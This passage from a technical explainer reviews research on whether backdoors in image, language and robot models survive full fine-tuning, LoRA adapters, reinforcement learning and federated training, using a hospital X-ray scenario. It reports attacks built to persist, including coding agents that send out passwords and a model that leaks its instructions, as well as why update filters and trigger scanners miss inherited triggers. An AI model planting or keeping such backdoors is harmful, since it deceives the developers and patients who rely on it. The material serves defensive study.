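*L*<sub>bd</sub> is the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably does what the attacker wants on inputs with the trigger. θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step, and η is the learning rate. *G*<sub>bd</sub> and *G*<sub>cl</sub> are the gradients of the backdoor loss and of the loss on clean data. The dot means multiplying their matching components and adding the results.

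Suppose a network has two weights and a learning rate of 0.01. If the backdoor gradient is (2, 1) and the clean gradient is (−3, 1), their dot product is −5, so one step on clean data raises the backdoor loss by about 0.05 and weakens the backdoor. If the clean gradient is (3, 1), the dot product is 7, so the step lowers the backdoor loss by about 0.07 and strengthens the backdoor. A weight whose clean gradient is zero, like *v* in the linear model, adds nothing to the dot product.

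The formula also implies that if a backdoor starts with a lower loss, that loss must rise further before the backdoor fails. Zhan and colleagues tested both factors on variants of one backdoored coding model. When they varied mainly the backdoor's initial strength, the weakest variants kept 23% attack success after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. Variants whose gradients agreed more with the clean task also generally kept higher attack success. The approximation holds for one small step, and gradients change over thousands of steps, so it explains tendencies better than it predicts results.

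Unlike fine-tuning, distillation trains a student that does not inherit the teacher's weights. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that ordinary backdoors with near-perfect success in the teacher almost vanished in students trained on clean images. Clean images rarely activated the features that carried those backdoors, so the students had little chance to copy them. For the same reason, fine-tuning on clean images would tend to leave those features intact. A backdoor built into features that clean images constantly activate did pass to the students, so distillation does not reliably remove backdoors either.

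### Frozen layers and adapters

Many users freeze most of a model and train only its last layers. This leaves a backdoor in the frozen layers unchanged, and training can change only how the later layers use its signal. In the traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, the trigger still lowered accuracy after they retrained the final layers. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites an older attack that relied on frozen layers. Its success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the user trained every layer.

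An adapter leaves the whole base model frozen and adds a small correction to it. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three backdoored language models. They used two kinds of trigger and three classification tasks, and every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time before the clean training. With a rare word as the trigger, these attack success rates remained:

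| Model | Film reviews: full / LoRA | Product reviews: full / LoRA | Grammar: full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78% / 99.7% | 43% / 93% | 99.6% / 100% |
| RoBERTa | 14% / 99.7% | 46% / 99.9% | 99.9% / 100% |
| LLaMA | 34% / 100% | 99.6% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

LoRA left the rate at 84% or higher in all 18 combinations of model, trigger and task. Full fine-tuning brought it below 50% in eight combinations, but left it above 98% in all six that involved judging grammar.

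Luong and Chen explain LoRA's weakness by the size and direction of its correction. In a simplified linear analysis, the adapter outweighs the backdoor once its scaling factor exceeds:

$$
s^{*} = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}
$$

The two σ values are the largest singular values of the base model's layer and of the adapter, so they measure how strongly each can act on its input. ρ<sub>bd</sub> measures how strongly the trigger pushes the model towards the attacker's class. ρ<sub>eff</sub> measures how much the adapter favours the right class, minus how much the trigger disturbs it. If the ρ values are equal and the σ values are 20 and 0.5, the adapter needs a scaling factor above 40.

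This resembles the linear X-ray model, where the signs of disease had to outweigh the mark. In the experiments, the adapters' singular values were far smaller than the base models', so the adapters rarely came close to the threshold. Scaling up an adapter is a poor remedy, because a very large scaling factor also lowered accuracy on clean text.

Adapters stay small partly because the base model is often already good at the new task, which leaves few errors for training to correct. For example, a BERT model trained on film reviews classified 86% of product reviews correctly before any fine-tuning.

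### Weights that barely move

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but it changes some far more than others. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this in robot models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read the robot's own position.

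To test whether this matters, they put backdoors in different parts of the same 7-billion-weight model and then fine-tuned it on clean demonstrations:

| Where the backdoor was | Attack success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Parts that barely change | 95.3% |
| The whole model | 42.2% |
| Parts that change most | 10.8% |

This is good evidence that location matters, since the model and the tasks were the same each time. Small weight changes may not be the whole explanation, because the parts also do different jobs. The trigger was an object in view of the camera, and the image-processing parts may be better at recognising it.

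Zhou and colleagues call their attack INFUSE and compare it with an earlier one, BadVLA. Both sets of models went through clean fine-tuning before the tests:

| Test | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks, 7-billion-weight model | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| A second simulator, 4-billion-weight model | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| A real robot arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

These figures measure how much of its normal ability the robot loses when the trigger is present, not whether it performs an action the attacker chose, so they are not directly comparable with the rates for classifiers. In one real task, knocking over an object, a clean model succeeded in 46% of attempts without the trigger and 45% with it. The backdoored model succeeded in 44% without the trigger and 8% with it. Zhou and colleagues calculate the attack success rate as (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or about 79%.

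### Clean training that supports the backdoor

A backdoor can also survive in weights that do change, if the changes help preserve it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) studied an attack called P-Trojan, in which the backdoor's gradients point in much the same direction as those of the clean task. The backdoor made small language models refuse to answer when asked whether a film review was positive.

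The models then went through two rounds of clean fine-tuning. The first used film reviews, and the second used mathematics and programming problems with some film reviews mixed in. Cui and colleagues compared P-Trojan with an ordinary backdoor that used a fixed string of rare tokens:

| Model | Ordinary backdoor: at release | Ordinary: after first round | P-Trojan: after first round | P-Trojan: after second round |
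|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion weights | 87% | 4% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary backdoor's gradient had a similarity of 0.20 with the clean task's gradient (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions), and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean data. P-Trojan had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%. These results fit the formula for a single training step, but two backdoors are too few to show how much similarity a backdoor needs to survive.

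P-Trojan weakened when Cui and colleagues left the film reviews out of the second round for the 1.5-billion-weight model. Attack success fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell to 81%. Mixing the reviews back in raised accuracy to 88% and attack success to 100%. Freezing some of the weights also kept attack success at 100% and preserved more accuracy on reviews than mixing did, but the model lost most of its programming ability.

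Developers often replay old data or freeze weights to preserve a model's useful skills. In this experiment, both practices preserved the backdoor along with the skill it was attached to. The hospitals are in a similar position because they want to keep the laboratory model's ability to recognise urgent X-rays.

### Similar tasks and short training

If the new task is close to the old one, the features that carry the backdoor stay in use and the weights need fewer changes. Li, Wang and colleagues report results in *Dormant Backdoor* that illustrate this for an ordinary backdoor in an image classifier. They fine-tuned the classifier with LoRA on either other classes from the dataset the attacker had used to build the backdoor or a different dataset.

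| New task | Other classes, same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech101) | 79% | 4% |
| Flowers | 69% | 21% |
| Food | 99% | 40% |
| Pets | 79% | 57% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 83% | 64% |

The backdoor survived better on the similar task in every row. The range in the last column also shows that generalising from one dataset is risky, since the attack and the fine-tuning method were the same throughout. LoRA did not always preserve the backdoor, whereas it nearly always did in Luong and Chen's experiments. Their tasks all had two possible answers, while the tasks here required the model to learn new sets of classes, which may have forced larger changes.

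However, fine-tuning on an unrelated task does not always remove a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that made a language model reveal its confidential instructions once the input was long enough. They planted it using programming tasks and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. On sufficiently long inputs, the backdoor worked almost every time before this fine-tuning and about 40% of the time after it. The model sorted 91.55% of news articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that had no backdoor before fine-tuning.

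Length is an unusual trigger because ordinary training data can contain it. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues added 100 clean, correctly labelled examples that met the length condition to the data they used to plant a simpler version of the backdoor. Attack success fell to 78% when the trigger was one exact length, but stayed at 95% when it was any length above a threshold. A few harmless examples containing the trigger may therefore not be enough to remove it.

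The amount of training matters too, as does the variety of the examples. Zhan and colleagues studied a 7-billion-weight coding agent that had a backdoor that made it send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples, attack success had fallen from 100% to 20%. Another 3,100 steps on the same examples lowered it only to 17%. Starting from a point near the end of that run, 3,100 steps on new examples lowered it to 2%.

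One likely reason is that retraining a model on examples it already fits produces only small gradients. The comparison is confounded, though, because the new examples also recorded failed attempts at programming tasks, while the original ones were all successes. With 100 test inputs, a measured rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

### Agents trained further by reinforcement learning

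Developers of language models usually follow fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that this can leave a backdoor in place. Its models inserted security flaws into code when a trigger appeared, and they continued to do so after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the flaws became slightly more common, which the researchers thought might be noise or a result of improved ability.

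Zhan and colleagues tested a sequence closer to how developers build coding agents today. They fine-tuned backdoored models of three sizes on clean programming tasks, then trained them by reinforcement learning with rewards for fixing software problems. They did this with an ordinary backdoor and with one that an attacker had prepared to survive later training:

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary: after fine-tuning | Ordinary: after reinforcement learning | Prepared: after fine-tuning | Prepared: after reinforcement learning |
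|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors had all started at 100%, so fine-tuning removed most of their effect and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. The reward depended on solving clean tasks, so nothing penalised the agent for what it did when the trigger appeared. The reinforcement learning also lasted only 150 steps, at no more than a hundredth of the fine-tuning learning rate, so it probably changed the weights much less than fine-tuning did. A longer or more intensive run might have a different effect.

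In one test, where the trigger came as early as possible in the agent's work, attack success in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The test used 100 inputs, so the increase was only six cases and could be chance. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the increase would happen again.

The results also depended on the choice of training examples. In an earlier version of the experiment, the attacker's and the developer's data partly overlapped. After fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor still had an attack success rate of 40% in the 7-billion-weight model and 49% in the smallest one, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. An attacker who trains on public data that the developer also uses may therefore do better than the main results suggest.

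The largest model with the ordinary backdoor solved 20 of 300 programming problems before any further training, while its clean original solved 101. A customer who ran the same benchmark on both would have noticed the difference and had reason to be suspicious.

### Why the results differ so much

The clearest difference is between ordinary backdoors and those whose makers planned for later training. The rates below are all from after clean fine-tuning:

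| Study | Later training | Ordinary or earlier attack | Attack built to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Film reviews | 0–70% | 100% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulated robot tasks | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Programming tasks, 7-billion-weight model | 20% | 74% |

Fine-tuning can easily look like a good defence in a study that tests only ordinary backdoors. The researchers who built the stronger attacks also ran the comparisons with ordinary ones, so they had an interest in finding a large gap. But the gap appears in text classifiers, robots and coding agents, and some backdoors survive at nearly full strength, which is enough to show that fine-tuning does not reliably remove them.

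How well fine-tuning works for the hospitals therefore depends partly on where the backdoor came from. If the laboratory picked it up by accident from poisoned data, it may not have been designed to survive the hospitals' training, and full fine-tuning has a reasonable chance of weakening it. A deliberate attacker would expect customers to fine-tune the model and could design the backdoor to survive that. Even an accidental backdoor can last, though, as the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues showed.

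The other differences in results come from how much the weights changed, how similar the tasks were and how each study measured success. None of the studies varied all of these together, so the hospitals cannot look up how often a trigger survives fine-tuning in a case like theirs.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Some backdoors do nothing in the delivered model and start to work only after the user fine-tunes it on harmless data. The backdoor loss is high at delivery, but the gradients from the clean data keep lowering it.

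*Dormant Backdoor* reports such an attack on the five image datasets described above. The trigger worked less than 1% of the time before the user fine-tuned the model with LoRA and more than 99% of the time afterwards, even on datasets the attacker had not used.

Jin and colleagues tested a similar attack on medical images. They fine-tuned a compromised image network on clean tissue samples from three hospitals and tested it on samples from a fourth. The trigger changed the network's answer to "no tumour", as intended, for 72% of the images that contained a tumour. Accuracy on clean images was 88%.

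The 72% comes from a stricter measure than the usual attack success rate, which was 92%. The usual rate counts every image with the trigger that the network classifies as "no tumour", including healthy tissue and tumours it would have missed without the trigger. The stricter measure counts only images whose classification the trigger changed. For an older attack in the same test, the usual rate was 57% but the stricter one was 2%, so the trigger had almost no effect. The hospitals should use the stricter measure too, because they have only two classes.

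The hospitals should scan the model again after fine-tuning, because a scan of the delivered model cannot be expected to find behaviour that does not yet exist. The second scan may also fail. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned five compromised models to classify satellite images, then ran two trigger-inversion tools on them. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five and the other tool flagged none, although the trigger worked about 87% of the time. Even for the flagged model, the attacker's class was not among the five that Neural Cleanse ranked as most suspicious. However, a more specialised scanner flagged all five models of another type, CLIP.

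The attack that Jin and colleagues studied requires the attacker to guess roughly what the user's task will be. When they built the attack for photographs of house numbers and then fine-tuned the model on handwritten digits, the trigger changed almost no answers. But an attacker who supplies an X-ray classifier to hospitals could easily guess the task.

### Choosing how to fine-tune and what to measure

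Full fine-tuning on varied data gives the hospitals the best chance of weakening an inherited backdoor, if they have the resources for it. They often will for an image classifier. For a large language model that drafts reports, training an adapter may be the only practical choice, and the hospitals would then have to rely more on the model's history and on scans for backdoors.

| Method | What changes | Effect on an inherited backdoor | Practical advantage |
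|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights, though some barely move | Often weakens an ordinary one, but can leave it fully active | Adapts best to very different data |
| Partial fine-tuning | Only the chosen layers | Leaves anything in the frozen layers unchanged | Needs less computation and preserves existing skills |
| Adapter | Only the added weights | Usually leaves it active | Cheapest, and the base model still matches its original hash |

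Training an adapter leaves the base model unchanged, which helps if someone later discovers a problem with the laboratory's model. The hospitals can confirm that they still have exactly that base and test it with and without the adapter. But the adapter can still change the model's behaviour by switching on a dormant backdoor in the base.

To test whether fine-tuning removes triggers, the hospitals can plant harmless backdoors in copies of the model, as they would to check the scanner, and fine-tune those copies exactly as they intend to fine-tune the real model. They can then count how often each known trigger still changes an urgent X-ray to "routine". This is a better test than accuracy on clean X-rays, which will not show whether a trigger has been removed. For this test, the planted backdoors should also sit in different parts of the network.

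Attack success can rise and fall during training, so the hospitals should measure it at several points. To rule out a success rate of 1%, they need about 300 X-rays without a single successful attack. Even then, an attacker may have built a backdoor that lasts longer than the ones planted for testing.

The hospitals can also measure how far each part of the real model has moved. Zhou and colleagues use the average absolute change in the weights:

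$$
D_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{p=1}^{N_i} \bigl|\theta^{\text{after}}_{i,p} - \theta^{\text{before}}_{i,p}\bigr|
$$

Part *i* has *N*<sub>i</sub> weights, and θ<sub>i,p</sub> is the value of weight *p* before or after fine-tuning. If three weights change by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the result is the average, 0.02. A value close to zero means that fine-tuning has done little to remove any backdoor in that part, but it doesn't show that the part contains one. Zhou and colleagues also compare the part's activations on the same inputs before and after training, because a small change in the weights can sometimes have a large effect.

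If the planted backdoors survive fine-tuning, or the weights in large parts of the network barely change, the hospitals should not count ordinary fine-tuning as a safeguard. They would need to reject the model or use training designed to remove backdoors.

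## What joint training does to a trigger already in the starting model

When ten hospitals train together, the server combines ten updates in every round and can reject or limit any that look suspicious. Neither step checks the weights that the laboratory delivered. Training by honest hospitals may still weaken a trigger in those weights, but how much it does so varies widely between experiments.

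### Why filtering updates leaves the starting weights alone

Any round of joint training has this form, whatever rule the server uses to combine the updates:

$$
w_{r+1} = w_r + A(u_1, u_2, \dots, u_K)
$$

Round *r* starts with the global weights *w*<sub>r</sub>. A combining rule *A*, which can be federated averaging or a form of robust aggregation, merges the updates *u*<sub>k</sub> from each party *k*. With either kind of rule, the new model includes the old weights *w*<sub>r</sub> in full.

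Suppose the laboratory's backdoor depends on a single weight of 10, and each hospital's training happens to shrink this weight by about 2% a round. In the first round, five of the hospitals might send changes of −0.18, −0.19, −0.20, −0.21 and −0.22. The average and median are both −0.20, and a rule that picks the most typical update would also pick −0.20, so the weight becomes 9.80 in every case. Removing the trigger in one round would take a change of −10, which no hospital has any reason to send. If one did, a robust rule would probably reject it as an outlier.

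After 50 rounds, the weight is:

$$
10 \times 0.98^{50} \approx 3.6
$$

Whether 3.6 is enough depends on how much the signs of disease in the X-ray contribute to the score. If they contribute 3 in a typical urgent X-ray, the trigger still outweighs them after 50 rounds but stops working on such X-rays after about 60. It would keep working longer on X-rays with fainter signs.

The 2% is an assumption, and the real figure could be zero. *Neurotoxin* (2022) explains forgetting with a similar one-weight model. If honest participants need that weight for their own task, each round's updates may overwrite it, so the backdoor becomes less likely to survive over time. If they don't need it, their updates don't move it away from the attacker's value, as with the trigger's weight in the linear X-ray model.

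Averaging can also slow the forgetting. Suppose the trigger's weight starts at 10, and only one of ten equally large hospitals has images that affect it. If that hospital's training shrinks the weight by 2% a round, the average update shrinks it by only 0.2%, and after 50 rounds it is still about 9. A defence that takes the median instead would discard the one update that weakens the backdoor. Nine hospitals send no change and one sends −0.2, so the median is zero and the weight stays at 10.

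### What the defences look for

These rules work well against the threat they were built for. Suppose five hospitals send changes of +0.09, +0.10, +0.11, +0.12 and +4.00 for some weight, and the last hospital is dishonest. The plain average is 0.88. A norm limit caps the size of each update, and a cap of 0.20 lowers the average to 0.12. Krum uses only the update closest to its neighbours, here +0.10 or +0.11. Clustering methods group similar updates and discard those outside the main group. Some defences also add random noise to obscure any malicious contribution that remains after the cap. In a real model, the server compares updates that each cover millions of weights.

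In FLTrust, the server trains the current global model on its own small, clean dataset, then gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to its own. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, tested FLTrust with ten participants adapting a pretrained sketch classifier. It lowered attack success from 22% to 2% when 30% of the participants were malicious, and from 31% to 4% when 50% were. It gave no protection when all of them were malicious.

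A trusted dataset would not expose the laboratory's trigger either. The server would start from the same weights as the hospitals and also train on clean X-rays, so its update would look much like theirs.

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for updates that are too similar rather than too different. Participants who share a hidden goal tend to send unusually similar updates, while honest participants' updates vary because their data differ. The method links participants whose updates point in nearly the same direction and analyses the resulting network. In tests with up to four malicious participants out of ten, its average detection accuracy was 95.5%.

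Such defences usually depend on an honest majority. Chen and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the participants are malicious. *FedSurrogate* (2026), another recent defence, makes the same assumption and also assumes that nobody has compromised the server. All ten hospitals are honest and their server is not compromised, but their model still has a backdoor.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) shows that the defences respond to what most updates look like, regardless of who is honest. All the participants were honest, but some had unknowingly collected poisoned examples. Krum and FreqFed, which analyses frequency patterns in updates, kept attack success close to zero when fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, but failed when most did. An inherited trigger is even harder for these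 methods to counter, because the hospitals' data are clean and no update contains an attempt to plant it.

### A poisoned generator that supplies data in every round

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on this problem, though they studied a compromised generator rather than a single delivered model. The server uses an outside model to produce 10,000 synthetic examples for each task. The attacker inserts instructions into the server's requests, so some examples contain a trigger and carry the wrong label. The server trains the starting model on this data and sends it to the participants, who train it on their own clean data.

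After averaging the participants' models in each round, the server uses the same synthetic data again for distillation. The averaged model learns from a loss with two parts:

$$
L = \alpha\, L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{imitate}}
$$

*L*<sub>label</sub> is low when the model gives each synthetic example its stated label. *L*<sub>imitate</sub> is low when the model's answers match the average answers of the participants' models. In the main experiments α was 0.2, so *L*<sub>imitate</sub> had four times the weight of *L*<sub>label</sub>.

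If a synthetic picture of a dog contains the trigger and has the attacker's label, the label trains the averaged model to predict the attacker's class. Imitating the participants' models has the same effect if a little clean training has not removed the backdoor they started with. Imitation may well have been the stronger influence. When Li and colleagues raised α above 0.6, giving the poisoned labels more weight, attack success fell from 85% to 65%.

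They tested two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred, and a set of news articles in four classes, AG News. The federations had between 5 and 100 participants and trained for 50 rounds. For comparison, Li and colleagues also tested a conventional attack by a dishonest participant. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Setting | No attack | Dishonest participant | Poisoned generator |
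|---|---|---|---|
| 100 devices, similar data | 4% | 4% | 96% |
| 100 devices, dissimilar data | 8% | 8% | 94% |
| 10 institutions, similar data | 2% | 41% | 94% |
| 10 institutions, dissimilar data | 11% | 29% | 92% |

On CIFAR-100, the poisoned generator reached attack success rates of 82% to 90%, compared with 3% to 64% for the dishonest participant. On AG News, with ten institutions, the generator reached 71% to 76%. Clean accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of the unattacked models throughout.

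The dishonest participant did badly even though Li and colleagues helped it by amplifying its updates and adding triggered examples to the server's synthetic data. The server selected only ten of the 100 devices per round, so it would choose any one device about five times in 50 rounds. The generator affected every device before the first round and again in every later round.

The attack relied on putting the trigger in many synthetic pictures, which could have exposed it. The trigger was in 20% of the pictures from each class other than the attacker's, or about 1,800 of the 10,000 for CIFAR-10. Attack success passed 80% only when the share was above roughly 10%. Someone who looked through a few dozen of these pictures would probably have seen the trigger several times, provided it was visible and they recognised it as out of place.

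### How seven defences performed

Li and colleagues tried six defences that act on updates and one, pruning, that acts on the finished model. Pruning uses the participants' clean data to find neurons that may carry the backdoor and removes them. With ten institutions, the attack success rates and the losses in clean accuracy were:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, similar data: success / accuracy lost | CIFAR-10, dissimilar data: success / accuracy lost | AG News, similar data: success / accuracy lost |
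|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% / – | 92% / – | 76% / – |
| Norm limit | 72% / 3.1 points | 71% / 0.7 | 71% / 2.1 |
| Norm limit with noise | 80% / 15.3 | 69% / 18.5 | 40% / 11.5 |
| Krum | 93% / 1.7 | 84% / 44.4 | 75% / 1.1 |
| ClipCluster | 93% / 0.5 | 89% / 0.3 | Not reported |
| SignGuard | 93% / 0.2 | 90% / 0.2 | Not reported |
| RFOUT | 93% / 0.0 | 90% / 0.3 | Not reported |
| Pruning | 85% / 0.6 | 63% / 0.7 | 38% / 0.3 |

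Krum, ClipCluster, SignGuard and RFOUT barely changed the result on similar data, as expected from the aggregation argument. Krum also reduced accuracy by 44 points when the participants' data differed, probably because it keeps one participant's update and discards the other nine. For hospitals with very different patients, that would be a large loss of accuracy for almost no protection.

Li and colleagues call pruning the most effective defence. It offers the best combination of lower attack success and little lost accuracy, but other defences sometimes reduce attack success further. Norm limits did so on CIFAR-10 with similar data. On CIFAR-100 with dissimilar data, attack success was 46% with norm limits, 44% with added noise and 65% with pruning, and none of the three reduced accuracy by more than four points. The pruning result for CIFAR-10 with similar data needs checking, because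 the same two figures appear for the 100-device setting, which suggests a copying error.

It is hard to explain why norm limits lowered attack success in the experiments. In the one-weight example, a limit that halved every update would slow the forgetting to 1% a round and leave the trigger's weight at about 6 after 50 rounds instead of 3.6. Norm limits may have weakened the backdoor through their effect on the distillation step, but Li and colleagues do not investigate this. No defence in the table brought attack success below 38%, so the hospitals' model would still have a usable backdoor even with the most effective one.

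### Whether the starting weights are enough on their own

In the hospitals' case, the laboratory delivers one model and takes no further part in training. Li and colleagues used an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, to measure how much each of the two uses of the poisoned data mattered. The ten institutions in the experiment held similar data from CIFAR-10.

In this experiment, attack success stayed above 80% throughout when both the starting model and the distillation data were poisoned. Poisoning only the starting model did not sustain the attack when distillation used clean synthetic data. The backdoor worked at first, but attack success gradually fell to about 10%. This was still above the 2% of the unattacked model, so some trace of the trigger may have survived. Repeated poisoning during distillation was enough even with a clean starting model, though attack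 success took about 40 rounds to reach 80%.

This is good news for the hospitals, but in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, the trigger largely survived joint training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*, also trained a starting model on poisoned synthetic data, then ran 50 rounds of plain federated averaging with honest participants and no distillation. Attack success was still 94% to 99% on AG News, above 99% on film reviews, and 74% to 79% on CIFAR-10.

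A third result comes from research on watermarks, which developers can plant much like backdoors to prove that a model is theirs. In *WAFFLE*, Tekgul, Xia and colleagues (2020) trained a starting model on 100 deliberately mislabelled images, and it gave the planted label for all of them. After 100 to 250 rounds of honest training, it gave the planted label for an average of 27% of the images on a digit-recognition task (MNIST) and 15% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

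| Trigger in the starting weights only | Later training | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50 rounds, with clean distillation | About 10% |
| Li and colleagues (2023), CIFAR-10 | 50 rounds, averaging only | 74–79% |
| Li and colleagues (2023), AG News | 50 rounds, averaging only | 94–99% |
| Tekgul and colleagues, MNIST | 100–250 rounds, averaging only | 27% |
| Tekgul and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100–250 rounds, averaging only | 15% |

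The most likely explanation is that honest training had to change the model more in some experiments than in others. Tekgul and colleagues describe a model owner who starts from random weights, so the participants had to teach the model nearly everything. In the ablation, the server trained on clean synthetic data after every round, which gave the backdoor more chances to fade. The 2023 study had no such step, and its starting models had already learned from data similar to the participants'. Its researchers therefore expected training to converge quickly, before the backdoor had faded.

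The two CIFAR-10 results from Li's group also came from experiments with different triggers and numbers of participants. Accuracy on similar data was only 65% in the 2023 study, compared with about 82% for the ten institutions in the later study, which suggests that the 2023 participants had changed the model less. No experiment varied these factors one at a time.

The hospitals chose the laboratory's model because it was already good at their task, so their case is closer to the 2023 study than to a model trained from scratch. In the experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, 50 clean rounds raised a pretrained model's accuracy on the participants' training data only from 90.3% to 91.5%. Training a model that makes so few errors produces small updates, which may leave much of a backdoor intact.

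### How long a backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves

Studies of dishonest participants provide more evidence, because many follow the model after the attacker has left. The honest participants, like the hospitals, are then training from weights that already contain a backdoor.

Ordinary backdoors usually fade as joint training continues. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that attack success declined in the rounds after a single malicious update, and declined faster when the trigger resembled the honest participants' data. In the attack that Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) design in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, the attacker alters the final model just before release because honest updates would probably weaken anything planted earlier.

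Attackers can also design backdoors to last. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Traditional Threats* that 120 rounds after the attack, their method's success rate on traffic signs was over 50% higher than that of earlier attacks. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a longer test on CIFAR-10 with dissimilar data. After the malicious participants left, 400 rounds in, two older kinds of backdoor declined gradually, but the new one stayed effective for more than 1,000 rounds, even though the server used a defence that combined clustering, limits and noise.

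The ablation by Li and colleagues used an ordinary trigger, so its 10% result is weak evidence about triggers that a supplier designed to survive honest training. Backdoors built to survive a single party's fine-tuning often remained at nearly full strength, and averaging ten honest updates adds no step that targets them.

### Local training, distillation and dissimilar data

Training longer at each hospital before it sends its update changes the weights more per round, so it could speed up forgetting if the hospital's images affect the trigger at all. Tekgul and colleagues let participants go through their data 1, 5, 10 or 20 times per round. The planted labels survived for 24%, 30%, 23% and 31% of the MNIST images, respectively, and for 14% to 16% of the CIFAR-10 images in every case. The runs with longer local training had fewer rounds, so these figures do not isolate the effect of local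 training.

Longer local training did not stop the attack when poisoned data kept returning. Li and colleagues varied the amount of local training from half to two and a half times the amount of distillation. Attack success declined slightly but stayed above 80%.

Using less of the poisoned data also did little to weaken the attack. Li, Wu and Wang (2023), in *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, studied participants whose models had different architectures. Weights from such models can't be averaged, so the participants compared their models' answers on a shared synthetic dataset, which was again poisoned, and trained towards the average. Using 20% of the dataset in each round, rather than all of it, lowered attack success on CIFAR-10 by no more than about 12 percentage points. When 5% of the relevant images contained the trigger, attack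 success was still around 75%.

The same study found a weaker effect with five institutions and dissimilar news articles, where the attack succeeded only 20% of the time through the poisoned data and 42% through a dishonest participant. Reinforcement through shared answers therefore varies in strength between tasks, and in a small federation one dishonest institution can be a greater danger than the poisoned data.

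Dissimilar data made little difference in the main experiments with the poisoned generator. Attack success was two or three points lower than with similar data on CIFAR-10, and four to eight points lower on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the test images had an even mix of classes while each participant's training data did not. The trigger was reinforced in every round of these experiments, so the hospitals cannot tell from them how differences between their patients would affect a trigger that came only with the starting weights.

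The safest lesson is that if the hospitals want distillation, they should use images whose origin they know, because the server uses that data repeatedly. A generator from the same laboratory as the starting model could produce new poisoned examples after every round, which would reinforce a trigger that was fading.

### A supplied feature extractor that nobody trains

Many consortia would use the laboratory's model only as a frozen feature extractor. Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2026) call this federated transfer learning in *Let's focus*. In the sketch classifier by Perifanis and Pavlidis, the trained part had 12,810 of the model's 970,762 weights, or about 1.3%. A defence that examines updates would cover only changes to that 1.3%.

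Freezing the extractor makes attacks harder because a dishonest participant cannot train it to recognise a new mark. However, Arazzi and colleagues showed that a participant can still build a trigger from features that an untampered extractor already recognises. Their attack succeeded about 80% of the time on average, and 96.7% in the best case, across tests that included medical data.

If the supplier is the attacker, the frozen extractor works in its favour. Suppose the extractor summarises each X-ray in two numbers:

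| X-ray | Extractor's output |
|---|---|
| Healthy lungs | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Collapsed lung | (0.9, 0.2) |
| Collapsed lung with the mark | (0.1, 0.9) |

The hospitals' classifier receives only these two numbers, not the X-ray. If it classifies healthy lungs as "routine", it must do the same for the collapsed lung with the mark, because the two inputs are identical. More rounds, more data or a better aggregation rule cannot change this. A less complete backdoor might move the numbers only part of the way towards those for healthy lungs, and the result would then depend on the classifier the hospitals train.

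Arazzi and colleagues assume an honest extractor, so they do not measure how often a compromised one would succeed. *ShadowFPT* (2026) raises a related concern about models that process images and text. Participants train only a short prompt, a list of numbers that steers a frozen model, and the server sees only changes to that prompt. Most defences therefore examine a small part of the system while everyone relies on the same frozen model. However, the attacker who plants the backdoor in *ShadowFPT* is again a participant.

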